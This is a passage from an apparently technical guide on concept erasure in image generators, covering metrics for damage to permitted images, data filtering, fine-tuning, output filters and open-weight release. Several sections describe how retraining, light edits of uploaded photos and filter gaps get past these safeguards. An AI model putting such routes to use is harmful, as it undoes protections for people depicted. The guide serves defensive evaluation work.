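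Koma and colleagues trained with NudeNet and counted failures with a different detector, Open-NSFW2. They also had people assess 2,000 images for each of ten methods, and the results closely matched the automatic ones. Most teams will label far fewer images, but when an attack succeeds only a handful of times, someone can check every success in a few minutes.

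## Measuring the damage to permitted images

A model can pass every attack test because it has stopped drawing people properly. Image-based erasure is particularly prone to this. If a refusal holds whatever the prompt says, adding "swimwear catalogue", "anatomy textbook" or "Renaissance marble" can't switch it off. The model has to separate permitted images from forbidden ones by the picture alone, and a swimwear photograph has much the same skin, limbs and poses as a nude.

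A nude and a swimwear picture are hardest to tell apart early in generation, when their noisy latents can be nearly identical. Training the network to put clothes on the nude will therefore probably change the swimwear picture too. VisualErase's retention loss protects the clothed counterparts of the nudes, but those don't necessarily include any swimwear.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that erasing a concept with DUO may affect permitted concepts that look very similar to it. They suggest adding such concepts to the training pairs but leave that for future work. They also measured how much some lookalikes changed. After violence removal, DUO's pictures of ketchup differed from the original model's by 0.23 on LPIPS at the milder setting and 0.35 at the stronger one. The prompt-based methods scored 0.69 (ESD), 0.51 (UCE) and 0.20 (SPM), so damage to lookalikes isn't unique to training on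 images.

A developer also has to decide what is permitted. The judge that Xiang and colleagues built for VisualErase counts exposed female breasts, genitals and buttocks as explicit, but not swimwear, underwear or male chests. That rule forbids some medical drawings and much classical art, so a developer who wants to keep them needs a different rule and different training pairs. Xiang and colleagues measure the quality of permitted images only by FID and CLIP score on everyday captions, so their results don't show how well VisualErase still draws swimwear.

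### What an average can hide

Here is an invented example. A developer tests an erased model on 30,000 everyday captions, of which 60 describe people in swimwear. The model ruins all 60 pictures, and their CLIP scores fall from 26.5 to 16.5. The other 29,940 pictures keep their average of 26.5. The new overall average is

$$\frac{29{,}940 \times 26.5 + 60 \times 16.5}{30{,}000} = 26.48$$

which rounds to 26.5. Even if the 60 scores fell to zero, the average would drop by only 0.05. FID has the same problem, because it compares the mean and spread of image features over the whole batch. The ruined pictures shift the mean by just 0.2% of the distance that they moved themselves. A separate test of 60 swimwear prompts would show a failure rate of 100%.

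Another weakness of FID is that it ignores the prompt. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li and colleagues compared it with VQA Score, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well an image matches its prompt. Across 1,000 everyday captions, ESD's FID was almost the same as the original model's (58.01 and 58.03), but its VQA Score fell from 0.70 to 0.63. MACE, which edits the cross-attention weights, had a better FID than the original (55.99) but a much worse VQA Score (0.59). Its images apparently looked more like real photographs but followed their prompts less closely.

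### The illusion of high utility

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested whether safety training had weakened abilities that FID and CLIP score do not measure. Their main test, TIFA, turns each prompt into questions about the finished picture, such as how many dogs it contains or what colour the vase is. They generated one image for each of 4,081 prompts, and a vision-language model answered 25,829 questions about the images. They also used four of GenEval's tests, which cover single objects, pairs of objects, colours and counts.

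In the table, the TIFA and GenEval figures are percentages of correct results. "Food" and "Counting" are two of TIFA's eleven categories. Attack success is an average over four sets of attack prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP retrain the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones. SAGE is the paper's own method.

| Method | TIFA | Food | Counting | GenEval | CLIP score | FID | Attack success |
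|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
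| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

DES is the clearest example of damage that barely shows in FID and CLIP scores. Its FID improved and its CLIP score fell by only one point, but it lost 13 points on questions about food, which are unrelated to nudity. AdvUnlearn, the safest method in the table, lost 19 points on counting.

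"Illusion" is a little strong for the other methods, because CLIP score puts the methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. CLIP score reflects the damage but makes it look small. Among the earlier methods, each point lost on CLIP score went with a loss of roughly two to five points on TIFA. FID was a worse guide, since it ranks AdvUnlearn above STEREO and Safe Latent Diffusion, although both did far better than AdvUnlearn on TIFA.

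Yousaf and colleagues also argue that CLIP score can't show which subjects a model has become worse at drawing. As evidence, they report that DES's CLIP score for food is close to its scores for other categories. But they don't compare it with the original model's score for food, which might have been higher. Their results on another test, T2I-CompBench++, are more convincing. AdvUnlearn's score for drawing the right number of objects fell from 0.45 to 0.21 and its score for colours from 0.37 to 0.19, while its CLIP score fell only from 0.31 to 0.29.

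The damage was greater with long prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, the original model scored 56.1, compared with 44.7 for STEREO, 44.5 for DES and 34.0 for AdvUnlearn.

A single detailed test isn't enough either, because different tests give conflicting results. STEREO beat AdvUnlearn on TIFA but did worse on GenEval, where its accuracy on pairs of objects fell from 34.9% to 17.2%. Some categories are also small. RECE's apparent improvement on shapes, from 58.0% to 66.7%, may be only 12 more correct answers, because the published shape scores all fit a set of 138 questions.

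These comparisons don't include DUO, SafeGen or VisualErase. The closest method they do include is AlignGuard, which trains on image pairs under unsafe prompts and lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9. VisualErase kept the original CLIP score of 26.6 after nudity erasure, which is mildly encouraging because the other methods' rankings by CLIP score and TIFA closely matched, but it still needs the detailed tests.

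### Semantic collapse and a remedy

Yousaf and colleagues trace the losses to the text encoder. They scale each prompt's embedding $z_i$ to length one and measure how widely the embeddings of $B$ harmless prompts spread around their mean $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i - \bar z\|^2$$

$S$ fell to 80% of its original value after DES training and to about 72% after AdvUnlearn. A second check was whether each prompt kept the same nearest neighbours. In the original encoder, "three golden retrievers" should be close to "three dogs" and far from "cat". Safety training can pull all of these together and rearrange them, which the paper calls semantic collapse. Under DES, the food prompts lost the most spread, and categories with larger changes in spread or neighbours tended to lose more on TIFA.

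SAGE adds two losses to DES. One penalises the new encoder whenever its spread falls below the old one's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

The other is one minus the correlation between each prompt's similarities to its 15 nearest neighbours before and after training. It lets embeddings move as long as close prompts keep their relationships. Preserving those relationships exactly can bring back some of the unsafe ones, so SAGE adds the "nudity" embedding to every prompt before measuring the new similarities. Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 2.8% of attempts with this step and 14.0% without it.

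SAGE recovered most of what DES had lost, and attack success barely changed. Using either loss alone also raised the TIFA score, from 71.6 to 74.5 with the spread loss and to 76.0 with the neighbour loss. This is stronger evidence than the correlations that collapse causes the damage. However, SAGE may be slightly less safe than the figures suggest, because Yousaf and colleagues tried seven numbers of neighbours and chose one of the two with the lowest Ring-A-Bell success rate. That rate varied between 2.8% and 15.9% across the seven settings, with no clear trend.

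The remedy works only when training changes the text encoder. RECE, MACE and STEREO change the U-Net instead, so semantic collapse in the encoder can't explain the damage they do to permitted images. A developer using image-based erasure therefore needs some other protection. The obvious one to try is Park and colleagues' suggestion of adding lookalikes to the training pairs.

### Forms the damage can take

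The mildest damage is often a patch, like the mosaics SafeGen puts over nude sculptures. People can also disappear from the image entirely. A model edited with UCE drew landscapes when asked for "nudity", and it might do the same when asked for a life-drawing class.

Changes to a person's identity are harder to notice. A model trained to replace one singer's face with an invented one might also alter other women who resemble her. FID and CLIP score on everyday captions would not detect this, because neither measures whether the picture shows the right person. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found this kind of spillover with animals and art. After researchers erased "koala" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model had trouble generating tree kangaroos, and erasing one artist's style affected related styles.

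In other pictures the main subject is right but some details are wrong. Yousaf and colleagues show examples where a safety-trained model left out a bird's yellow beak and got the colours and number of some vases wrong. These pictures received higher CLIP scores than the original model's correct ones.

Details can also end up on the wrong object, which *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) calls attribute leakage. If a developer erases cars and someone asks for a red car beside a bench, the bench may turn red. After erasure with RECE, the attribute appeared on the erased object in about 24% of cases and on the other object in about 57%. UCE had the lowest leakage rate, but it was still above 50%.

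### Who bears the damage

The only comparison by sex in these studies is the LPIPS test in which DUO changed pictures for "woman" more than pictures for "man". Park and colleagues ran the same test on three prompt-based methods, using 128 images per prompt.

| Method | "Woman" | "Man" |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| SPM | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| DUO, milder setting | 0.33 | 0.14 |
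| DUO, stronger setting | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The makeup of DUO's training images can't fully explain the gap, because UCE and SPM use no image pairs and also changed images of women more than images of men. Stable Diffusion may have learned to associate women with nudity more closely than it does men. LPIPS also measures change rather than harm, so if the original model sometimes drew a nude for "woman", part of the gap is the intended removal of nudity. A fairer test would count how many permitted images of women and of men each model spoils.

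None of these studies breaks down its results by skin tone or culture. Uneven effects are plausible because a nudity detector may make more mistakes on some skin tones, and a model trained to cover bare skin could mistake traditional dress for nudity. These possibilities are worth testing, but the studies provide no evidence for them.

### A test set for permitted images

A useful test set has to concentrate on images that everyday captions rarely describe. For a model with nudity erased, it could look like this:

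| Group | What the prompts describe | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | Swimwear, wrestling, bare male chests, medical drawings, classical sculpture | Whether the picture is still there, without blur or added clothes |
| Detailed prompts | Several objects with set numbers, colours and positions | Each detail separately |
| Varied people | Men and women of different ages, skin tones, builds and styles of dress | Failure rates for each group |
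| Ordinary scenes | Food, animals, streets | Losses far from the erased concept |

Every person described in the near-neighbour prompts should be clearly adult, because the original model may generate an explicit picture from an innocent prompt. For violence, the near neighbours would include ketchup, surgery and stage fights. For a celebrity, they would be people who look like her or have the same job.

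The developer should run every prompt on both models with the same starting noise and sampler settings. Even the original model often fails, scoring only 63.6% on TIFA's counting questions, so a failure counts as damage only if the original got that picture right. By chance, the erased model will also get some pictures right that the original got wrong. Suppose that, of 200 swimwear prompts, only the original model gets 30 right and only the erased model gets 10 right. The net loss is 20 pictures, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{30+10} \approx 6.3$ pictures, so a loss of that size is unlikely to be chance.

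Measuring how much the pictures have changed can help find cases to look at, but it doesn't replace this count. In *Detect-and-Guide*, a steering method called SEGA changed the pictures considerably, with an FID of 33.47 against the original model's images, yet its VQA Score stayed at 0.70.

### When to stop training

Before seeing any results, the developer should set a maximum attack success rate and a maximum loss for each permitted group. The groups need separate limits because, in an overall average, a gain on street scenes could offset the loss of every medical drawing. The developer then saves the model at several points in training, runs both kinds of test on each version, and discards any that exceeds a limit. If several remain, the safest is probably the right choice for a published model, whereas a company with other safeguards around its service can choose the least damaged.

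Plotting safety against damage also helps. If damage starts to rise sharply for little extra safety, as it did with DUO, that is a sensible place to stop unless more safety is needed to meet the limits. The limits can also be used to choose between similar versions. In SAGE's experiments, the version with only the neighbour loss had a TIFA score of 76.0 and an attack success rate of 1.7%, and the full version had 75.4 and 1.2%. A limit of 1.5% on attack success would rule out the first version, despite its higher TIFA score.

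Stopping training early doesn't always reduce the damage. In DES training, the spread of the embeddings fell sharply at the start and then partly recovered, so an early version could be more damaged than a later one. The version that scores best on one set of prompts may also have done so by chance, so the developer should measure its final scores on prompts and seeds that weren't used to choose it.

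Sometimes no version of the model meets both limits. Adding the damaged near neighbours of the erased concept to the permitted training images and retraining is then better than loosening the more inconvenient limit. If retraining fails, the developer may have to erase a narrower concept or accept in writing that the model will no longer draw certain permitted things.

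## Deciding what a released system still needs

A model that stays within its limits on attacks and damage is only part of the system people will use. The developer also chose the training data before erasure began and can add filters afterwards. How much the data and the filters each matter depends on whether the developer runs the model itself or publishes the weights.

### What cleaner training data achieves

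Removing unsafe images before training should leave less to erase later. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured the effect by training the same model repeatedly on data with different amounts of unsafe material. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators, which also supplied some of the computing power.)

The model is a flow-matching transformer with 1.2 billion weights, and its text encoder, T5-Gemma, stays fixed during training. The full training set contains 7.94 million captioned pictures, all from other image generators. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe in nine categories that include nudity, violence, weapons and disasters. The researchers removed these images for one model and duplicated them for others. They also trained on smaller sets to separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from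 that of their number.

Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts chosen to bring out unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, with duplicates | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
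| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

The proportion of unsafe images in the training set seems to matter more than their number. Two of these models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, which led to 26.2% unsafe outputs when mixed into a million pictures and 20.6% when mixed into nearly eight million. When the unsafe share was held at 1.2%, cutting the training set from 7.9 million images to 1 million made no statistically significant difference. The smallest set, with 100,000 images, gave a worse result than its share predicts, perhaps because it was too small to train a good model.

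However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher share of unsafe images also trained on such images more often, about 310,000 times at 1.2% and 2.5 million times at 9.6%. To separate the effect of share from that of repetition, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long, which matched the 1.2% model's exposure. On the same prompts, 18.8% of its outputs were unsafe, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model. That gap could be chance. The rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed during the second half of training, which is better evidence and suggests that further repetition adds little.

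Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. It also made no difference to harmless prompts, for which every model produced about 1% unsafe images. On unsafe prompts, filtering the original data lowered the rate of unsafe images from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues report a larger drop of about 10 percentage points, but they measure it from the 28.2% rate they got after raising the unsafe share of the training data to 5%.

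Removing unsafe training images helped more in some categories than in others. The share of outputs showing nudity or sexual content fell from 7.7% to 5.1%. Weapons made up more than a third of the unsafe training images, but removing them lowered the share of outputs showing weapons by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer with limited time should therefore filter nudity first.

### Why unsafe images remain

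The model trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time, possibly because LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only pictures that four different judges all considered safe. The stricter filter removed another 14.7% of the data and lowered the rate to 13.6%.

In the data that LlavaGuard had passed, at least two of the other three judges flagged 1.0% of the images. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to explain the remaining unsafe outputs. That is right for most of them, but 1.2% of flagged images had added 4 points, so a hidden 1% could account for the 3 points that the stricter filter removed. Those 3 points could also be luck. Five training runs on the filtered data, which differed only in their random seeds, averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%. (The published table of those runs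 has identical values in its first row and first column, so it may contain a copying error.)

Some of the remaining flagged images may be false alarms. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were presumably still crude, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the filtered model's outputs, about the same as for the models trained on 0.6% and 1.2% unsafe images. Evidently, it can flag pictures as unsafe because they are malformed. The finished model's rate also depended on the judge, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four. A picture of a flood or a rifle can count as unsafe here, although many developers would allow it.

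The text encoder also contributes to unsafe output, because it learned what unsafe words mean before this training began. Replacing T5-Gemma with CLIP lowered the rate of unsafe images from 16.6% to 14.7%, and Safe-CLIP, which adds safety training to CLIP, lowered it further to 9.6%. The generator using Safe-CLIP was trained on data filtered by LlavaGuard alone. Friedrich and colleagues didn't combine Safe-CLIP with the four-judge filter, so the lowest achievable rate is unknown.

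They think much of the rest comes from the generator's ability to combine harmless things. A model that has seen boxing matches, red paint and dark streets could draw a bloody assault without having seen one. Swimwear, bare shoulders and statues might be enough for a nude. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out others. When they trained on 1.5 million real photographs that had passed the LlavaGuard filter, the unsafe rate was 23.1%, well above the rate for generated pictures. Perhaps real photographs offer more varied material to combine.

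If that explanation is right, better filters won't solve the problem, because they check training pictures one at a time and can't remove a combination that no single picture shows. Image-based erasure can train on that combination. A developer who has filtered the data therefore still has a reason to use erasure, although the study didn't test the two methods together.

The remaining failures also depend mostly on the random seed. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of the test prompts on the filtered model with 16 seeds each. About 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% occasionally did and 2% always did, so someone who keeps retrying will often succeed.

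### When users retrain the model

Further training can make an open model less safe even when nobody intends it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four judges considered safe. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered data and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data, so the advantage from filtering shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3.

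The fine-tuned models may have produced more unsafe images because they had become better at making realistic pictures of any kind. Overtraining could also have contributed, since the 20,000 steps showed the model each picture more than 1,600 times. When the researchers repeated that schedule on the Safe-CLIP model, it produced distorted images that the judge flagged as unsafe. But just 1,000 steps raised the T5-Gemma model's unsafe-image rate by the same 8.7 points, so distortion can't fully explain the increase. The Safe-CLIP model's rate roughly doubled in that shorter run, from 9.2% to 18.6%.

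Later fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after ordinary fine-tuning, found that even harmless training could undo the effects of several safety methods. Its tests include adapting a model to other languages and to specialised subjects. Before publishing a refusal-trained model, a developer should therefore fine-tune it on a few ordinary image collections and repeat the safety tests.

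Deliberate retraining on unsafe images removes protection much faster. In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that ESD stopped protecting a model after about two training iterations and SafeGen after about ten. Several of them also developed SafeGen, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weakness.

Patronus is their attempt at a more durable defence. It starts with the decoder, which turns the finished latent into pixels. Training teaches the decoder to reproduce permitted images $x_b$ but turn unsafe images $x_u$ into a blank:

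$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\|D(E(x_b)) - x_b\|^2 + \beta\,\|\phi(D(E(x_u))) - \phi(0)\|^2$$

$E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder, $\phi$ extracts features with an image-recognition network, and $0$ is a blank image. The decoder never receives the prompt, so this part of the refusal can't depend on the prompt's wording. It works like an output filter, except that users can't simply delete it, because the model needs a decoder to produce an image.

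Patronus then prepares both the decoder and the U-Net for retraining. At each step, the developer makes a temporary copy of the model, trains it on unsafe images for $K$ steps as an attacker might, and measures how well each intermediate version $\theta_k$ still refuses. The real weights $\theta$ then change to reduce the total failure:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta_k)$$

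Another loss preserves permitted images. The aim is to find weights from which the usual retraining makes little progress towards unsafe pictures.

Li and colleagues report that Patronus still worked after 500 iterations of malicious training. That is far better than two or ten, but still few compared with the 1,000 to 20,000 steps Friedrich and colleagues used for harmless fine-tuning, although the two kinds of training aren't directly comparable. The Patronus team claims protection only within a given training budget, and the developer has to guess in advance which kinds of retraining to simulate. A protected decoder also adds little protection to a model whose original decoder is already public, because people can still use the old one.

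In DUO's impact statement, Park and colleagues warn that attackers might manipulate the erasure process to make a model more harmful. Nothing in DUO's mathematics requires the preferred image in each pair to be the safe one. Park and colleagues therefore advise developers to run DUO before they release the weights. If the original weights are already available, publishing an erased version protects only people who choose to use it.

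The training material deserves the same care, because a public set of matched unsafe and safe pictures would save an attacker much of the work. Li and colleagues restrict even SafeGen's test prompts to researchers whose institutions approve the request. Friedrich and colleagues released their models for research only, behind an access check.

### When the user supplies a photograph

Many image generators can also edit uploaded pictures. *ForceForget* (2026) examines erased models in this setting and warns that current erasure methods leave risks. One is that the user can upload a picture that already contains unsafe content, so the model only has to preserve it.

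With SDEdit, a light edit adds little noise to the uploaded image and skips the early steps of generation. This could be a particular problem for SafeGen, which may have most of its effect in those steps. VisualErase gives the most weight to nearly finished images, so it may work better on light edits. A developer can check by editing pictures at several noise levels, since a test that always starts from pure noise won't show how either method handles light edits. Many newer editors use the uploaded image as an additional input, and they need their own tests.

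The upload can also be innocent, such as a school photograph that someone wants to turn into a nude. Erasure helps directly here, because a model that can't draw explicit nudity can't add it to a photograph. But it protects only against what the developer defines as "unsafe". VisualErase's judge permits underwear and swimwear, so a model trained to that standard could still put a stranger in lingerie. The picture might be acceptable for a professional model who had agreed to it but abusive for someone who hadn't, and the image doesn't show whether the person agreed.

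A hosted service can check the photograph and the request together and refuse to undress anyone, even partially. The GPT-based service that twice declined to replace Taylor Swift's face shows that such refusals happen, and that they can block legitimate work. Once the weights are public, users can avoid these checks, leaving only the limits on what the model can draw.

### Offensive words in a picture

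Newer generators can also draw legible writing, including offensive words, which nudity erasure doesn't address. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) found in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX, DeepFloyd IF and other leading models would all draw insults, slurs and sexual terms on request.

They tested three ways to detect such pictures automatically. One reads the text in the image and passes it to a classifier for toxic language. The others are Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter and a detector trained on several kinds of unsafe scenes. The table gives the percentage of images each flagged.

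| Generator | Text reader and classifier | Stable Diffusion filter | Unsafe-scene detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8 | 46.5 | 16.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.4 | 33.2 | 14.0 |
| Infinity | 64.8 | 31.2 | 9.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6 | 34.3 | 6.4 |
| SDXL | 49.7 | 27.5 | 6.6 |

Detectors built for visual scenes aren't enough. The text-reading software does best on images from FLUX, which also spells most accurately. Small spelling mistakes can make the software miss a word that a person would easily recognize. But some of the images it missed, especially those from models that spell less accurately, such as SDXL, may contain nothing a person could read either, so those misses may not be real failures.

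Filters that see only the prompt or only the extracted words also make errors because they lack context. They can't tell whether "yellow fever" is the name of a disease, as on a hospital poster, or a sexual reference, as it can be next to a picture of certain people.

Existing safety training did badly because it damaged harmless writing almost as much as offensive writing. On a measure of spelling changes, Safe-CLIP altered offensive words by 2.77 and harmless ones by 2.75. AURA, which weakens the parts of a network most active during toxic text, altered offensive words by 2.56 and harmless ones by 2.20. ESD seemed more selective, but Kumar and colleagues could test it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which struggles to write legibly even without it.

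Their own remedy retrains the CLIP text encoder to treat an offensive word as a similarly spelled harmless one. This prompt-based approach may suit the problem better than image pairs would, because an insult and an innocent word may differ by a single letter, in any typeface, while a nude and its clothed counterpart differ in a large visible area. The remedy doesn't apply to Infinity, which uses a different design, and if the weights are open, someone could put the old encoder back.

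### How much filters miss

Developers usually rely on filters to catch the unsafe images a model can still generate after training, but filters also miss some. In SafeGen's user study, participants looked at 100 images that Stable Diffusion had generated from attack prompts with its safety filter on. On average, they considered 22.35% of the images sexually explicit. The paper's introduction gives the filter's miss rate as 23.8% and doesn't explain the difference.

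Either figure may understate how often the filter fails. The participants counted explicit pictures among all 100 images, but some of the prompts may not have produced anything explicit even before filtering. If only 60 of the pictures had been explicit before filtering and 22 got through, the filter would have missed 37% of them. However, the study used prompts designed to cause trouble and a filter from 2022, so a newer filter could do much better on ordinary prompts. The filter rarely blocked harmless images, and Li and colleagues suspect that its designers accepted more misses to achieve this.

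A filter is most useful behind a model that already refuses. Suppose 5% of attacks get an explicit picture out of an erased model and the output filter misses 22% of explicit pictures. If the two failures are independent, 1.1% of attacks succeed. But the nudity that gets past erasure may be blurred or partly covered, which makes it harder for the filter to recognise. If the filter misses half of those pictures, 2.5% of attacks succeed. The developer should therefore test the filter on explicit pictures that the erased model still produces, because the filter's published accuracy was measured on other images.

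A success rate of only 1.1% still gives someone a 50% chance of producing an unsafe image within 63 attempts. A hosted service can limit the number of attempts or close an account after repeated blocks.

Safeguards inside the generator can also reinforce each other. Adding the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion to SafeGen raised the share of nudity removed from 92.8% to 98.2%, but on ordinary captions it lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, from 24.33 to 22.85. The true gain in removal is uncertain because SafeGen's own removal rate varied between experiments.

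Some safeguards change the request without blocking it. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned "safety prompt" to the end of every request, made of embeddings that correspond to no real words. Training adjusts only these embeddings, leaving the generator unchanged, to steer unsafe prompts away from unsafe pictures and towards edited safe versions. Each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing content) has its own embedding, which makes it easy to add another category.

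Yuan and colleagues have the service add a safety prompt to each request. They report an average unsafe rate of 5.84% and generation 3.8 times faster than with earlier moderation methods. This is attractive for a company that can't retrain its model quickly, but someone running an open model can leave the prompt out.

### Hosted and open-weight release

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Open weights |
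|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Reduces unsafe output at little cost to quality | Present in every copy, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Trained refusal | Reduces the load on the filters | Present in every copy, but deliberate retraining can remove it quickly |
| Prompt filter or safety prompt | Covers every request, and the company can update it | Users can leave it out |
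| Output filter | Checks the finished picture whatever the prompt was | Users can remove it |
| Limits on attempts and accounts | Make repeated attacks harder | Not available |

A hosted service can rely on all five, so it can accept a gentler refusal. It should still train some refusal into the model, because a filter that misses a fifth of explicit pictures is a poor sole defence. Prompt and output filters work best together. A prompt filter can stop a request to humiliate a named person even if the picture would look harmless, and an output filter can stop a nude generated from an innocent prompt.

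The developer of an open-weight model has to rely almost entirely on filtering the data and training a refusal. Both should be done before the first public version, since nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded. Besides the text-free test, the developer needs to test whether a small amount of retraining restores explicit images. If it does, the developer has to decide whether the model is acceptable without the refusal, because some users will run it that way. Alternatives include hosting the model instead of releasing its weights, or publishing a model trained on more strictly filtered data.

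Shipping a filter with open weights is still worthwhile. Most people who install a model probably keep the default settings, so a filter protects them from unwanted images and helps businesses that want to use the model responsibly. But developers shouldn't rely on it to stop anyone who wants unsafe images.

### Developers' claims and the law

A company can describe the safeguards it used, but only testing the released model can show how well they worked. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, was trained on filtered data, but in the ESD tests it still produced more than half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4.

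Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year, with the steepest increases for hate and self-harm. Nudity stayed roughly flat, which would make sense if developers filter sexual content but pay less attention to the rest. Newer models also follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so the trend doesn't prove that safeguards have become weaker. A model can also meet its developer's policy and still fail this test if the policy covers only illegal images, because the test also counts weapons and disasters. Friedrich and colleagues sent their results to the developers before publication and call for more openness about each model's safeguards.

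The legal risk is greatest for sexual images of real people and of children. European Union bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ordinary safety scores can't show that a model complies with laws on illegal content. Friedrich and colleagues stress that their unsafe rates aren't a legal assessment, and that they didn't train or test on illegal content because they couldn't lawfully do so. Most developers face the same restriction. Checking for illegal material requires a lawful, specially designed test and qualified experts to review the results.
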